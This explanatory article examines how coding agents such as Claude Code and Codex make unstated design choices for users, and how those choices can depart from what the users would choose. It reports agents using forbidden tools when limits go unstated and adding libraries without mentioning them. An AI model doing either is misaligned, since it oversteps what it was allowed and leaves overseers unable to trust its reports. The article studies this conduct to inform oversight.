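# How coding agents choose libraries, services and architectures, and how those choices differ from what their users would choose

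## What does a coding agent decide on a person's behalf?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps, with little direction at each one. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a feature or a fault in ordinary language, and the agent tries to add the feature or fix the fault by changing the code. Use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

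A coding agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Principals rarely decide everything in advance, so the agent decides the rest as it works. Many of these decisions are trivial, such as what to name a variable. Some are design decisions, which are choices among working alternatives that affect cost, safety or how easily the program can be changed later. Examples include which company stores the data, which outside code the program relies on and how the program is divided into parts.

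In a hypothetical example, a small bookkeeping firm in Munich runs a website where customers log in to see their accounts. The firm's only developer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and types "let customers upload invoices".

### From the request to the finished change

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the results, repeated until the task is complete. For the invoices, gathering context means searching the repository (the project's files and their change history) for the code that handles customer accounts. The agent also loads any context file, which contains written instructions about the project. It may find a precedent, a way the project's existing code solves a similar problem, such as letting customers upload a profile picture.

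Programmers have published many libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs can use, for receiving files through a web page. The agent runs a command that downloads one. The library is now a dependency, meaning outside code that the project relies on, usually a named package at a given version. A manifest file lists the project's dependencies. Next, the agent writes code that sends each invoice to a storage service through the service's API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that other programs can make of it. It also writes the configuration, which holds settings such as the storage service's address. It then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected, and fixes what fails. If the developer has asked for it, the agent also commits the result, adding the change to the repository's history.

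In many teams the work then goes into a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that people can review before anyone merges it into the project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the author creates a branch (a separate line of work), commits changes to it, opens the request, discusses it with collaborators and merges it when it is ready. An agent can do much of this alone. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that researches a repository, plans and makes code changes on a branch in the background, and can open the pull request.

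### Suggesting a choice and enacting it

A chatbot without tools can only answer in text. If it recommends a storage service and prints some code, the developer still has to open an account, type the install command and paste in the code, and she can change her mind at any of these steps. Autocomplete tools, which propose the next lines as a programmer types, give her a similar chance. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) points out that she sees each suggestion she accepts.

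That opening can disappear with an agent. Lulla and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks for a login system. The agent may import bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords, or install a similar one named passlib, and mention neither in its reply. If nobody reads the code changes systematically, the new dependency may go unnoticed until a security audit or a licence scan. The example is an illustration, not yet a finding, because the paper is a protocol for an experiment that will measure, among other things, how fully agents disclose the libraries they add.

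Wu and colleagues note that an agent's command can delete data, or its file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished change. An agent with the bookkeeping firm's cloud credentials could also create the storage space itself, which would then exist whether or not anyone merged the pull request.

Permission settings limit this to some degree. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before editing files or running shell commands. In recent versions, Anthropic has made an automatic mode the default for interactive sessions. In this mode, a classifier screens most of the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user. Because the classifier only screens for risk, it would probably allow a reputable library that the firm doesn't want.

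### What four words leave open

The invoice request leaves at least seven design decisions to the agent. The last column is a rough judgment of how hard each would be to undo.

| Decision | Some workable answers | Undoing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service | A cloud company's file storage; the project's own database; the web server's disk | Hard once customers have uploaded files: someone must move them and rewrite the code that calls the service |
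| Region | Frankfurt; Ireland; Virginia | Hard: the files need a new home in another region |
| Access rules | Only the customer who uploaded the file; everyone at that customer's company; anyone with the link | The rule is easy to change, but nobody can recall an invoice that a stranger has already read |
| Upload library and version | One of several packages; a package the project already has; code written from scratch | Easy at first, harder as more code calls it |
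| File limits | PDF only, or photographs too; 5 or 50 megabytes | Easy |
| Timing of processing | While the customer waits; later, from a queue | Moderate: a queue brings extra parts that someone must run and watch |
| Place of the code | Inside the existing accounts code; in a separate program | Moderate, and harder as other features build on it |

The amount of code a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the agent picks S3, the file storage of Amazon's cloud business AWS, which keeps files in containers called buckets. Whoever creates a bucket must choose its region, the part of the world where its files are stored, and this choice is a single short word in the project's files. AWS's *Creating a general purpose bucket* warns that nobody can change a bucket's name, owner or region after creation. AWS gives delay, cost and regulation as reasons to prefer one region over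 another, and the files never leave the region unless someone explicitly transfers them. For a Munich firm that handles other companies' invoices, a bucket in Virginia could be a legal problem.

That word may be in an infrastructure-as-code file, a text file that describes servers, networks and databases so that a tool can create them. Terraform, described in HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?*, is a common example of such a tool, and an agent can both write the file and run the tool. Changing the region takes one edit before the run, but afterwards the bucket exists and soon holds real invoices that would have to be moved. Claude Code's undo function has a similar limit. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edits, but Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on databases, APIs and deployments (software put into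 live use).

Adding the upload library involves several decisions, which Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) separate in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. The agent must decide whether to use an outside library at all, which package and version to use, whether a dependency already in the project would do, and how to record the result in the manifest. The first decision is the build-or-buy choice, between writing a feature from scratch and using an existing library or service ("buying" costs nothing when the library is free). A package usually brings in other packages that it depends on. The firm takes on all of their licence terms and security holes, and has to keep up with their updates. These obligations and risks may not affect whether the upload page works. Code that adds a redundant library can still pass every test, so Singla and colleagues want benchmarks that score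 the choice itself.

Timing and placement are part of the program's architecture, which is how it is divided into parts and how those parts communicate. If the site reads each invoice while the customer waits (synchronous processing), the code is simple, but a large file makes the page hang. A queue, a waiting list that a separate process works through, avoids this but adds components to the system. Either could be right for a small firm, depending mostly on how many invoices it expects. Experienced developers disagree about leaving such decisions to an agent. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study of how they use agents, 13 respondents found agents suitable for high-level plans such as architecture and 23 did not. One of them wrote that many of the agents' architectural decisions "can come to bite back".

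The delay in that remark matters for the whole table because lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier or design once other parts of the system depend on it, grows with use. The firm could replace its storage service in an afternoon during the first week. After two years of invoices, with the tax reports and the search page reading from the same service, the job might take a month.

### Why people do not simply say what they want

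Real requests leave out a great deal. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) took the opening requests from a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, and kept the 718 that set out a programming task. A language model then sorted the contents of these requests into categories such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the motivation. In 88% of the requests, developers stated only the bug or the feature they wanted, sometimes with minor details such as a link or a date. The same was true of 7% of the problem descriptions in two standard tests of coding agents.

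Kim and colleagues looked only at opening messages, and people often add detail later. Their categories also come from the standard forms for reporting bugs and requesting features, and none covers a preferred library or service. If a user wrote "store them in S3", those words could have been counted as part of the feature. The 88% therefore measures how bare requests are in general, not how often people leave the choice of tool open.

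Requests are bare largely because adding detail takes effort. To answer all seven rows of the table in advance, the firm's developer would have to learn the options, compare them and write down the results, which is a large part of the work she hoped to hand over. Of the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. The sample came from social media and a paid survey panel, so it does not represent developers at large. Anthropic also advises users to "Delegate, don't dictate". The developer can't easily tell which details will help, either. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by 8 percentage points, while giving steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference.

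People leave other preferences out of their requests because these seem too obvious to mention or are written down elsewhere. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, a widely used security guide, recommends a list of permitted file types, a size limit and new file names generated by the application. The British Department for Education's *Handling files* adds a storage limit for each user and a check that a file's contents match its stated type. A developer who has to follow rules like these is unlikely to repeat them each time she asks for an upload button, and an agent that has never loaded them can follow them only by coincidence.

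Some preferences come to mind only when something violates them or somebody asks. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up conference organiser, Nikos, who wants to restrict who sees what in his paper-reviewing software. The paper's tool asks him whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, which reminds him that he also wants authors' names hidden from reviewers. In a second version, an ordinary agent gives Nikos a long written plan in which only the reviewers are anonymous, and he accepts it without noticing that there was anything to decide. The bookkeeping firm could likewise not notice that a region had been chosen for it until a customer's lawyer asks where the invoices are stored.

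### How an agent fills the gap

*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, classifies how agents handle a missing detail. An agent can ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on with its assumption marked, carry on as though the assumption were fact, or leave out the affected part without explanation. For the invoices, the agent might mark its assumption with one line in its closing summary, saying that files are stored in Virginia and which setting to change if that is wrong. If the agent doesn't mention it, the developer has to find the word in the settings file herself. Either way, the agent has used its default, the option it chooses when neither the request nor the project points to one.

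*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when the missing detail is a rule. The researchers prepared 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with something vague or absent, and ran five models in four harnesses (a harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages what it sees). With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of the tasks and kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs. When the researchers removed the statement of what was off limits, completion stayed at 77.5% but compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and respected the unstated rules. When the goal was missing instead, completion fell to 13.8%, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in roughly one run in ten in three of the harnesses, and in about one in four in the fourth.

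Huang and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden tools within the agent's reach, so the 4.7% is not an estimate of everyday behaviour. An agent also can't obey a rule it has no way to learn, and their rules concerned access and permission rather than library preferences. But the contrast between the two kinds of gap probably applies to the bookkeeping firm too. If the developer had forgotten to say what she wanted built, she would have found out at once. She forgot instead to say where the invoices may go, and a working upload page doesn't reveal that omission.

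That page raises three questions that call for evidence. The first is what agents choose when the choice is left to them. The second is whether the principal would have chosen differently. Such a difference is a departure, and identifying one requires a stated standard of comparison, because the firm never wrote down a choice of its own. The third is whether anyone at the firm would notice a departure when customers can upload their invoices and every test passes.

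## When does an agent's choice depart from what the person would choose?

Whether an agent's choice departs from what the person would choose can depend on who is asked and how much they know about the options. Suppose the agent at the Munich bookkeeping firm stores the uploaded invoices in the Frankfurt region of S3, Amazon's file storage. The developer reads the change and says she would have saved the files on the web server's own disk. She might answer differently after an afternoon of reading, and the firm's owner might object to both options.

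### Four standards of comparison

The developer's immediate preference is what she would pick if somebody asked her on the spot. Here she would pick the disk, because she has used it before and it needs no new account. By this standard, the agent departed from her choice.

Her informed preference is what she would pick after studying the options. If she learned that the disk will be full within a year and that a disk failure would destroy the invoices, whereas S3 keeps several copies of each file, she would choose S3 herself. The agent's model was trained on far more documentation about storage than she has ever read, so the agent sometimes picks the option she would prefer before she has studied the alternatives.

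The organisation's rules may require a different choice. For example, the owner may have promised customers, in a contract the developer has never seen, that only the firm's German hosting company will hold their documents. The web server belongs to that company, so the contract would allow storing documents on the server's disk but not in S3.

The remaining standard is the choice that best serves the principal's goals. The firm wants its invoices to be safe, cheap to keep and where its customers expect them to be. The hosting company also sells a storage service that keeps several copies and would comply with the contract. This service would meet the firm's goals better than either the developer's choice or the agent's, but neither of them considered it.

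S3 therefore matches the developer's informed preference but fails the other three standards. If the owner had made no such promise, S3 might have failed only her immediate preference, and the agent would have been right to depart from that preference.

If researchers count every difference from a developer's immediate preferences as an error, they will penalise the agent even when it chose differently because it knew more than she did. Using her informed preferences instead can excuse almost any choice, because someone can always claim that she would agree if she understood more. To prevent this, researchers have to fix how long she studies the options and who supplies the information. If the agent writes the comparison she reads, her "informed" answer may repeat the agent's default.

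Rules are easier to check, but they cover few decisions and can be out of date. Goals matter most, though it can take years to see how well a choice served them. It also matters whose preferences count, since the principal can be a person or an organisation. In this example, the developer and her employer want different things.

### Four kinds of departure

Departures also differ in how much they matter. In many cases, the developer wouldn't care if someone pointed out the difference. For example, the agent might install one upload library when she would have installed another, but both work and have active maintainers.

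The person does care about matters of taste, although nothing breaks when the agent chooses differently. She may like short functions, or prefer a small library she knows to a large one she doesn't. She has to read and maintain this code, and unfamiliar code takes longer to read. The extra time is usually small and spread over many occasions.

It is more serious when the agent violates an unstated constraint, such as the owner's promise to customers or a ban on certain software licences. One sentence in the request would have prevented the problem. The harm has little to do with the quality of the agent's choice, since S3 may be excellent storage and still put the firm in breach of contract.

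Some choices break no rule and go against nobody's taste at the time, but have hidden problems that appear later. The agent might pick a service that is free for the first thousand invoices and expensive after that, or leave out a queue that the system will need once customers start sending large scans. The developer would have chosen differently had she foreseen the problem, so the choice departs from her informed preference and her goals. She would often have made the same choice as the agent if she had followed her immediate preference.

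A departure that seems harmless now can become a problem later. The developer may not care today which of two upload libraries she gets, but she could face unexpected work in two years if the maintainers of hers have abandoned it. A single rate of departure is also misleading unless it is broken down by kind, because a 3% rate is worse than a 30% rate if the 3% are all broken contracts and the 30% are all choices the developer is indifferent to.

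### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees for decades. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar enough, she will usually approve what he proposes for fear of picking something worse, which gives him real authority.

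Their model gives the principal's expected payoff as

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

B is the value to her of the best option. E is the probability that she has informed herself about the options, in which case she takes the best one. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate. He has informed himself with probability e, and if he has, he recommends his own favourite, which on average gives her a fraction α of B. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence between her interests and his. The last term, g(E), is the effort it takes her to inform herself.

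Suppose a manager has a subordinate who always finds an option (e = 1) and whose favourite is worth 90% as much to her as the best option (α = 0.9). If she studies one decision in five, she receives 0.2·B + 0.8·0.9·B, or 92% of B, the value of her best option, before counting her effort. Studying every decision would add only the other 8%, so in the model she checks less as the subordinate gets better. She also checks less when she has too many decisions to oversee, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that an overloaded principal "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

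The bookkeeping firm's developer is in much the same position. She has the formal authority to reject any pull request, but if she understands the options behind only 8 of the 40 decisions in one, the agent has real authority over the other 32. Her approval of the whole request is then weak evidence of what she wanted in those 32 cases.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, which is close to how people use agents that act first and report afterwards. The subordinate needs no prior approval, and the principal can stop or reverse his project later, at a cost. She does so only when the loss from keeping it exceeds the cost of reversing it. Suppose moving the invoices out of S3 would take 40 hours, and leaving them there would add 10 hours of work over the years. A sensible developer leaves them there, so the project's history contains no correction to show that she would have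 chosen differently.

Bengt Holmström's work on delegation, including *On The Theory of Delegation*, deals with how much freedom to give an expert. The principal names a set of permitted decisions, and the better-informed expert chooses among them. A larger set lets the expert use more of what he knows, but it also lets him do more damage if he wants something different from the principal. The firm's developer could write "use any storage that our hosting company sells" and leave the rest to the agent. That would rule out the breach of contract without requiring her to compare products, but it only works if she knows about the contract. Such limits can enforce constraints that somebody remembers, but they mostly won't prevent hidden later costs.

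### Where the comparison with an employee fails

In these theories, the expert departs from the principal's wishes because he wants something for himself. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, that may be perks, better career prospects or less work. A coding agent can depart from the user's wishes without such a motive. It may choose S3 simply because S3 was common in the code its model learned from, much as a conscientious new employee might set everything up the way his last company did.

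The model predicts that a subordinate works harder the more private benefit he expects and the less his boss interferes. With no private benefit, he makes no effort at all. A coding agent with no private stake still works through the whole request, and close supervision doesn't discourage it, so the developer's only reason to limit her checking is the time it takes. For the same reason, being overloaded doesn't help her as it helps a human manager, whose subordinates show more initiative when the manager is too busy to intervene.

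A company can curb an employee's self-interest by offering him a share of the profits or threatening to dismiss him, but neither remedy has an obvious equivalent for a habit an agent picked up in training. Agents built on the same model also tend to share their defaults, so a thousand firms using the same agent may all end up with the same unsuitable storage service, whereas human employees' habits would differ from firm to firm.

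Congruence still applies to coding agents, because α measures how well the recommended option suits the principal, regardless of why it was recommended. For the same reason, a departure from what the person would choose is poor evidence of bias. A model can have a default without any motive behind it, but a motive is still possible, since a model's maker could gain when the model recommends the maker's own services. Testing for that requires a different comparison, such as one with the choices of models from unaffiliated companies.

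### When is checking worth the time?

In theory, a principal should inform herself about some decisions and not others. In an invented example, a feature involves 40 design decisions, and the agent gets 4 of them wrong by whichever standard the developer cares about. Each mismatch takes 6 hours to repair.

If she delegates everything, she spends 24 hours repairing the 4 mismatches, at 6 hours each. If she makes all 40 decisions herself at half an hour each, she spends 20 hours and, by assumption, makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that something, perhaps the agent itself, flags 8 decisions for her to check, including 3 of the 4 mismatches. She then spends 4 hours checking those decisions and 6 hours repairing the unflagged mismatch, for a total of 10 hours.

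The gain depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, each row changes only what its first column describes.

| Assumption | Delegate everything | Decide all 40 | Check 8 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Each repair takes 1 hour | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Each decision takes 3 hours to study | 24 | 120 | 30 |
| The flags are random | 24 | 20 | 23.2 on average |
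| One repair takes 40 hours, the others 1 hour each; the flags catch the big one | 43 | 20 | 5 |
| The same, but the flags miss the big one | 43 | 20 | 44 |

Checking the flagged decisions is better than full delegation when it takes less time than the repairs it prevents, so full delegation is better when repairs are quick or decisions are hard to study. In the starting case, checking takes 4 hours and catches 3 mismatches, so it saves time if each repair would take more than 80 minutes. If each repair would take 6 hours, checking stops saving time once each decision takes more than two and a quarter hours to study. A developer who knows nothing about cloud storage could easily need longer than that.

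Most of the benefit comes from how well the flags identify mismatches. Checking eight decisions picked at random would catch 0.8 of a mismatch on average and save less than an hour overall. The last two rows are the main concern. The flags catch three out of four mismatches in each, but the totals are 5 hours and 44 hours. A tool that counts the mismatches it finds, but not the time needed to fix them, could belong in either row. The mismatches that take the most time are likely to be choices that are hard to undo, such as the storage service and its region.

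Assuming that the developer makes no mistakes is optimistic. If she would get 2 of the 40 decisions wrong, deciding everything herself takes 20 + 12 = 32 hours, more than leaving it all to the agent. The number of mismatches also depends on the standard used to count them. She might immediately prefer something else in ten cases, but six of those are matters of indifference or taste, where keeping the agent's choice does almost no harm.

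Hours are also a poor unit for some harms. Nobody can repair a breach of contract with a customer in 6 hours of programming.

### What developers ask of their models

The firm's request left out the contract with its customers, and no request could have included everything of this kind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give AI systems to contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation, and contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily so. They work anyway because law, custom and shared expectations fill the gaps. A builder whose contract doesn't mention rubble left in the garden still knows he should remove it.

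Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can use surrounding norms to fill the gaps in an incomplete agreement, as people do. An agent with this ability could infer from general norms that it should protect the bookkeeping firm's customers' invoices from strangers, but it could not infer what the firm's owner in Munich promised in a private contract.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have, includes guidance on filling gaps in a user's instructions. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the final goals behind them. The document also lists "background desiderata", which are implicit "standards and preferences a response should conform to". For example, a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch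 to a different programming language from the one already in use.

That example is easy because the language is visible in every file of the project. The category also includes the owner's promise, but the agent would have no evidence of it. Anthropic also warns Claude against the opposite mistake of assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and says it should ask in cases of genuine ambiguity.

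Once a user has stated an immediate preference about how something should be done, Anthropic gives it priority, even if the model thinks another choice would serve her goals better. Claude can object to her way of fixing a bug but should still try to fix it that way. Until she states a preference, the agent has to weigh all four of the standards above.

In the October version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) likewise asks them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction. If the intent is unclear, the model should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess" where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. When acting as an agent, it should lean towards caution, minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

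This advice is useful for the invoices. The agent could choose an upload library without asking, since the developer can easily replace it in the first week. It should ask about the storage region, or at least choose one that would be acceptable under most plausible circumstances, which for a firm in Munich favours Frankfurt over Virginia. OpenAI adds that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. That would be a new cause of the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe.

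OpenAI's guidance also tells models to assume, in general, that users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human being". This is sensible for guessing whether someone wants a polite email, but less useful for choosing a storage service. Suppose 80% of small firms are happy with S3. An agent that always picks S3 will be right more often than one that chooses at random, but it will be wrong for the same 20% every time. Those firms have unusual contracts, budgets or existing systems, and many may not know that they are unusual.

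OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal. The rule doesn't cover defaults that arise without that goal, so a model could follow it and still choose the same supplier for every firm.

None of these documents is evidence of how agents behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation. It also says that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", and the Munich contract is an example of that problem. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, but the August 2026 changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's capabilities and limits, so the guidance on implied intent probably remains.

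### How studies stand in for the principal

The most direct way to find departures would be to ask users what they want before an agent starts, then compare their answers with what it does. Few studies do this, because it takes a long time (half an hour per decision in the example above) and most of the answers would be about choices users don't care about. Researchers usually compare the agent's choices with something easier to obtain.

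| Comparison | Nearest standard | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written by people | Immediate preference | Whether this principal would have chosen the same, or whether those people chose well |
| Choices by unaffiliated models | None of the four | Whether any person would agree with either model |
| Written rules | The organisation's rules | Preferences and constraints that nobody wrote down |
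| Expert judgement | Informed preference or goals | Private facts about the principal, and costs that the experts did not foresee |

Changes written by people show what people actually chose. They are most informative when a person and an agent did the same task in the same project. A study that compares all the agents' changes with all the people's changes may be comparing different kinds of work. For example, if a team gives its agents routine updates and keeps the risky work for itself, the agents will look cautious. People also choose under deadlines and out of habit, and an AI assistant may have written some of the code under their names.

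Departures from what the person would choose are easiest to identify when there are written rules. Huang and colleagues could measure exactly how often agents broke rules because the researchers had written the rules themselves. Rules in working projects are less reliable. A context file may have been written two years ago and never updated, so an agent that ignores it might be doing what the team now wants.

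Experts can judge choices that no rule covers, without knowing whether a person or an agent made them. But their verdict depends on what they know about the person or firm the choice is for. A panel of storage specialists would probably approve of S3 in Frankfurt for a small bookkeeping firm, but it would be the wrong choice for this firm.

Acceptance is also an unreliable substitute for the developer's own choice. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why a developer who merged a change and never undid it was not necessarily content with it. She may have approved it because she knew too little to object, or kept it because reversing it would be more trouble than living with it.

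Even asking the principal can change the answer, because the question can bring a preference to mind, as with the conference organiser in Kasibatla and colleagues' example. If a researcher asks the developer where the invoices should be stored, the developer may check with the owner, who mentions the contract. Her answer is then better than the choice she would have made unprompted on an ordinary working day.

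## Which tools do agents pick when nobody names one?

The simplest way to learn an agent's defaults is to give it a new project, ask for a feature without naming a tool, and note what it picks. Ong and Vikati did this 2,430 times with Anthropic's Claude Code in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026). They publish through Amplifying, a company that tracks which developer tools coding agents choose.

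The researchers used four new projects: a project-management website built with Next.js (a framework for web applications), a data-processing service in Python, an invoice-tracking app that runs entirely in the browser, and a small command-line tool. They wrote 100 requests, five wordings for each of 20 categories of tool, and gave the agent the ones relevant to each project. Some were instructions, such as "add user authentication", and others were questions, such as "i need a database, what should i use". Three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) each answered every request three times, and the researchers reset the project's files after every answer.

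A separate Claude Code process then read each response to identify its main tool. It found a main tool in 2,073 responses (85%). In more than half of the other 357, Claude Code had asked a question or requested permission instead of choosing a tool.

### The type of project matters more than the wording

A few categories had an overwhelming favourite. The models picked GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for testing and releasing code automatically, in 152 of 162 cases in its category (94%). They picked Stripe for payments in 64 of 70 cases (91%) and custom code in the other six. Redux, a well-known library for managing data in browser apps, received none of the 88 picks in its category, although the models mentioned it 23 times.

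In most categories, the most frequent pick varied by project. The table shows that pick for each of the three larger projects, with its share of the identifiable picks.

| Category | Next.js website | Python service | Browser app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 100% | Railway, 82% | Vercel, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 90% | PostgreSQL, 77% | Supabase, 70% |
| Login | NextAuth.js, 91% | Custom code, 100% | Custom code, 44% |
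| Email | Resend, 88% | Custom code, 43% | Resend, 59% |
| File storage | Vercel Blob, 48% | The server's own disk, 65% | Amazon S3, 38% |

Some of this dependence is trivial, because the Python service already used the FastAPI framework and Claude Code picked FastAPI every time somebody asked about that layer. Ong and Vikati acknowledge this for a couple of categories. The hosting picks are more informative, since a Python service can run on almost any host. Claude Code never picked Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud for hosting.

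Rewording a request had less effect. On average, 76% of the wordings in a category led to the same top tool. When a request was repeated word for word, the agent picked the same tool in all three runs for 73% of requests. For package managers, the programs that download and update libraries, all three runs agreed 93% of the time, but the choice still depended on the wording, with only three of the five wordings leading to the usual top tool.

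File storage, which the Munich bookkeeping firm needs for its invoices, was one of the five categories where picks changed most when a request was reworded. Picks also changed between models. In February, Claude Code usually saved a Python project's files on the server's disk, as the firm's developer would have done. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, put the same requests to a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5, which picked Amazon's S3 in 69% of the Python cases. Judged by the developer's immediate preference, an agent that matched her choice in February would have departed from it in July, even though her request and project were the same.

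The percentages for single projects rest on little data. Each comes from at most 45 responses, because three closely related models answered the same five questions three times each. Combining the projects can also hide disagreement between models. Ong and Vikati report that the three models had the same top pick in 18 of 20 categories (90%), but their project-by-project lists show agreement in 38 of 54 combinations of category and project (70%).

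### How often agents build the feature themselves

Ong and Vikati labelled 252 of the 2,073 picks (12%) as custom code, where Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of adopting a tool. The share was highest, at 69%, for feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users and off for others. The researchers reread 50 of the custom picks and found that about four in five were clearly built from scratch and the rest were ambiguous. Counting only the clear cases would put the overall share nearer 10%.

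The "custom code" label also includes code that depends on outside libraries. Every login system in the Python project counted as custom, but Ong and Vikati describe these systems as using the libraries passlib and python-jose. Claude Code had only avoided using a login service, so a developer who took "custom code" to mean no new packages would be mistaken.

The July rerun suggests that newer models write custom code considerably more often. The table shows custom code as a percentage of picks, overall and in six categories.

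| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| Caching | 0 | 27 | 33 | 46 | 57 |
| Monitoring | 12 | 24 | 32 | 35 | 42 |
| Forms | 18 | 15 | 27 | 59 | 48 |
| Login | 52 | 50 | 42 | 50 | 64 |
| Email | 32 | 15 | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Feature flags | 66 | 64 | 78 | 75 | 71 |

The February report gives lower rates than the July one for the first three models, such as 9.5% rather than 11% for Sonnet 4.5. Both figures are consistent with the same 77 custom picks, divided by all 810 responses in February and by the 699 with an identifiable pick in July. The choice of denominator could affect the comparison between models, because Fable 5 made an identifiable pick in 94% of its responses and the February models did so less often. But the rate still doubles when divided by all responses, from 9.5% for Sonnet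 4.5 to 20.1% for Fable 5, at least in these projects.

The rise is steep in caching, monitoring and forms, while email and feature flags ended close to where they started. Amplifying treats building as a trait of the newer generation because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both trained on data up to January 2026, come within a point of each other. This evidence covers only two models from one company. They also ran in Claude Code months after the earlier three, so changes to Claude Code itself could have contributed.

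Caching shows why it is hard to say whether building more often is better or worse. A cache stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. The standard tool is Redis, a separate program that holds data in memory and lets several servers share it. When asked to "add caching" to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, while Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the project. Its stated reasons were that the project had no Redis or database and that an in-memory cache suits a program running as a single process.

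For a starter project with no users, that is probably what a good engineer would do, and a developer who studied the options might well agree. But if the business grows and runs the site on three servers, each server will keep its own cache, and a customer may see an old balance on one page and a new one on the next. Fable 5 left a useful note with each of the 16 caches it wrote, naming Redis as the replacement. Of its 163 custom builds, 53 (33%) named a specific product to move to. Some of these notes are in the code and some are in the agent's closing summary, so a developer who reads neither will miss them.

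Agents may also build a feature themselves when the service they would otherwise use needs an account that only the user can open. In one exchange in the July data, Fable 5 wrote its own login code instead of using Supabase for this reason.

How often agents write their own code instead of using an existing tool depends on which categories a study covers. Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in 14% of its picks in the February study. A month later Amplifying tested the same model, again in Claude Code, on 12 mostly new categories, and the rate was 33%. The new categories included permissions (who may do what in the program), where Opus 4.6 built its own system 81% of the time. A study with more categories like payments and hosting, where agents tend to use existing services, would find a lower rate.

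Amplifying has described the same models both as building and as buying. In February, Ong and Vikati summarised their biggest finding as "agents build, not buy", based on the 12%. In July, the company cited the same 12% but wrote that its earlier study had "found a model that buys". The February counts hadn't changed, but the company now had a higher number to contrast them with.

Amplifying sells tool makers measurements of when coding agents choose their products and advice on getting chosen more often, so it benefits commercially if they believe that agents' picks matter a great deal and that the right changes can shift them. This interest gives it no obvious reason to favour Stripe over a competitor, and anyone can recount the February picks, because the prompts, raw responses and extracted picks are public. The counts deserve more trust than phrases such as "a deferred sale", the July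 report's term for a custom build whose notes mention a product.

### A different agent and a different language

Other agents may not share Claude Code's defaults. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, on 60 requests in the 12 new categories. It used five projects, adding one in Go and one in Rails, and collected 1,452 picks.

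Codex and Claude Code had the same favourite in 7 of the 12 categories. In six of these, the favourite was custom code, which is weak agreement because two custom search systems, for example, may have little in common. In the seventh, it was Grafana, a tool for collecting and viewing a system's logs. Overall, the agents chose custom code at similar rates, 28% for Codex and 33% for Claude Code.

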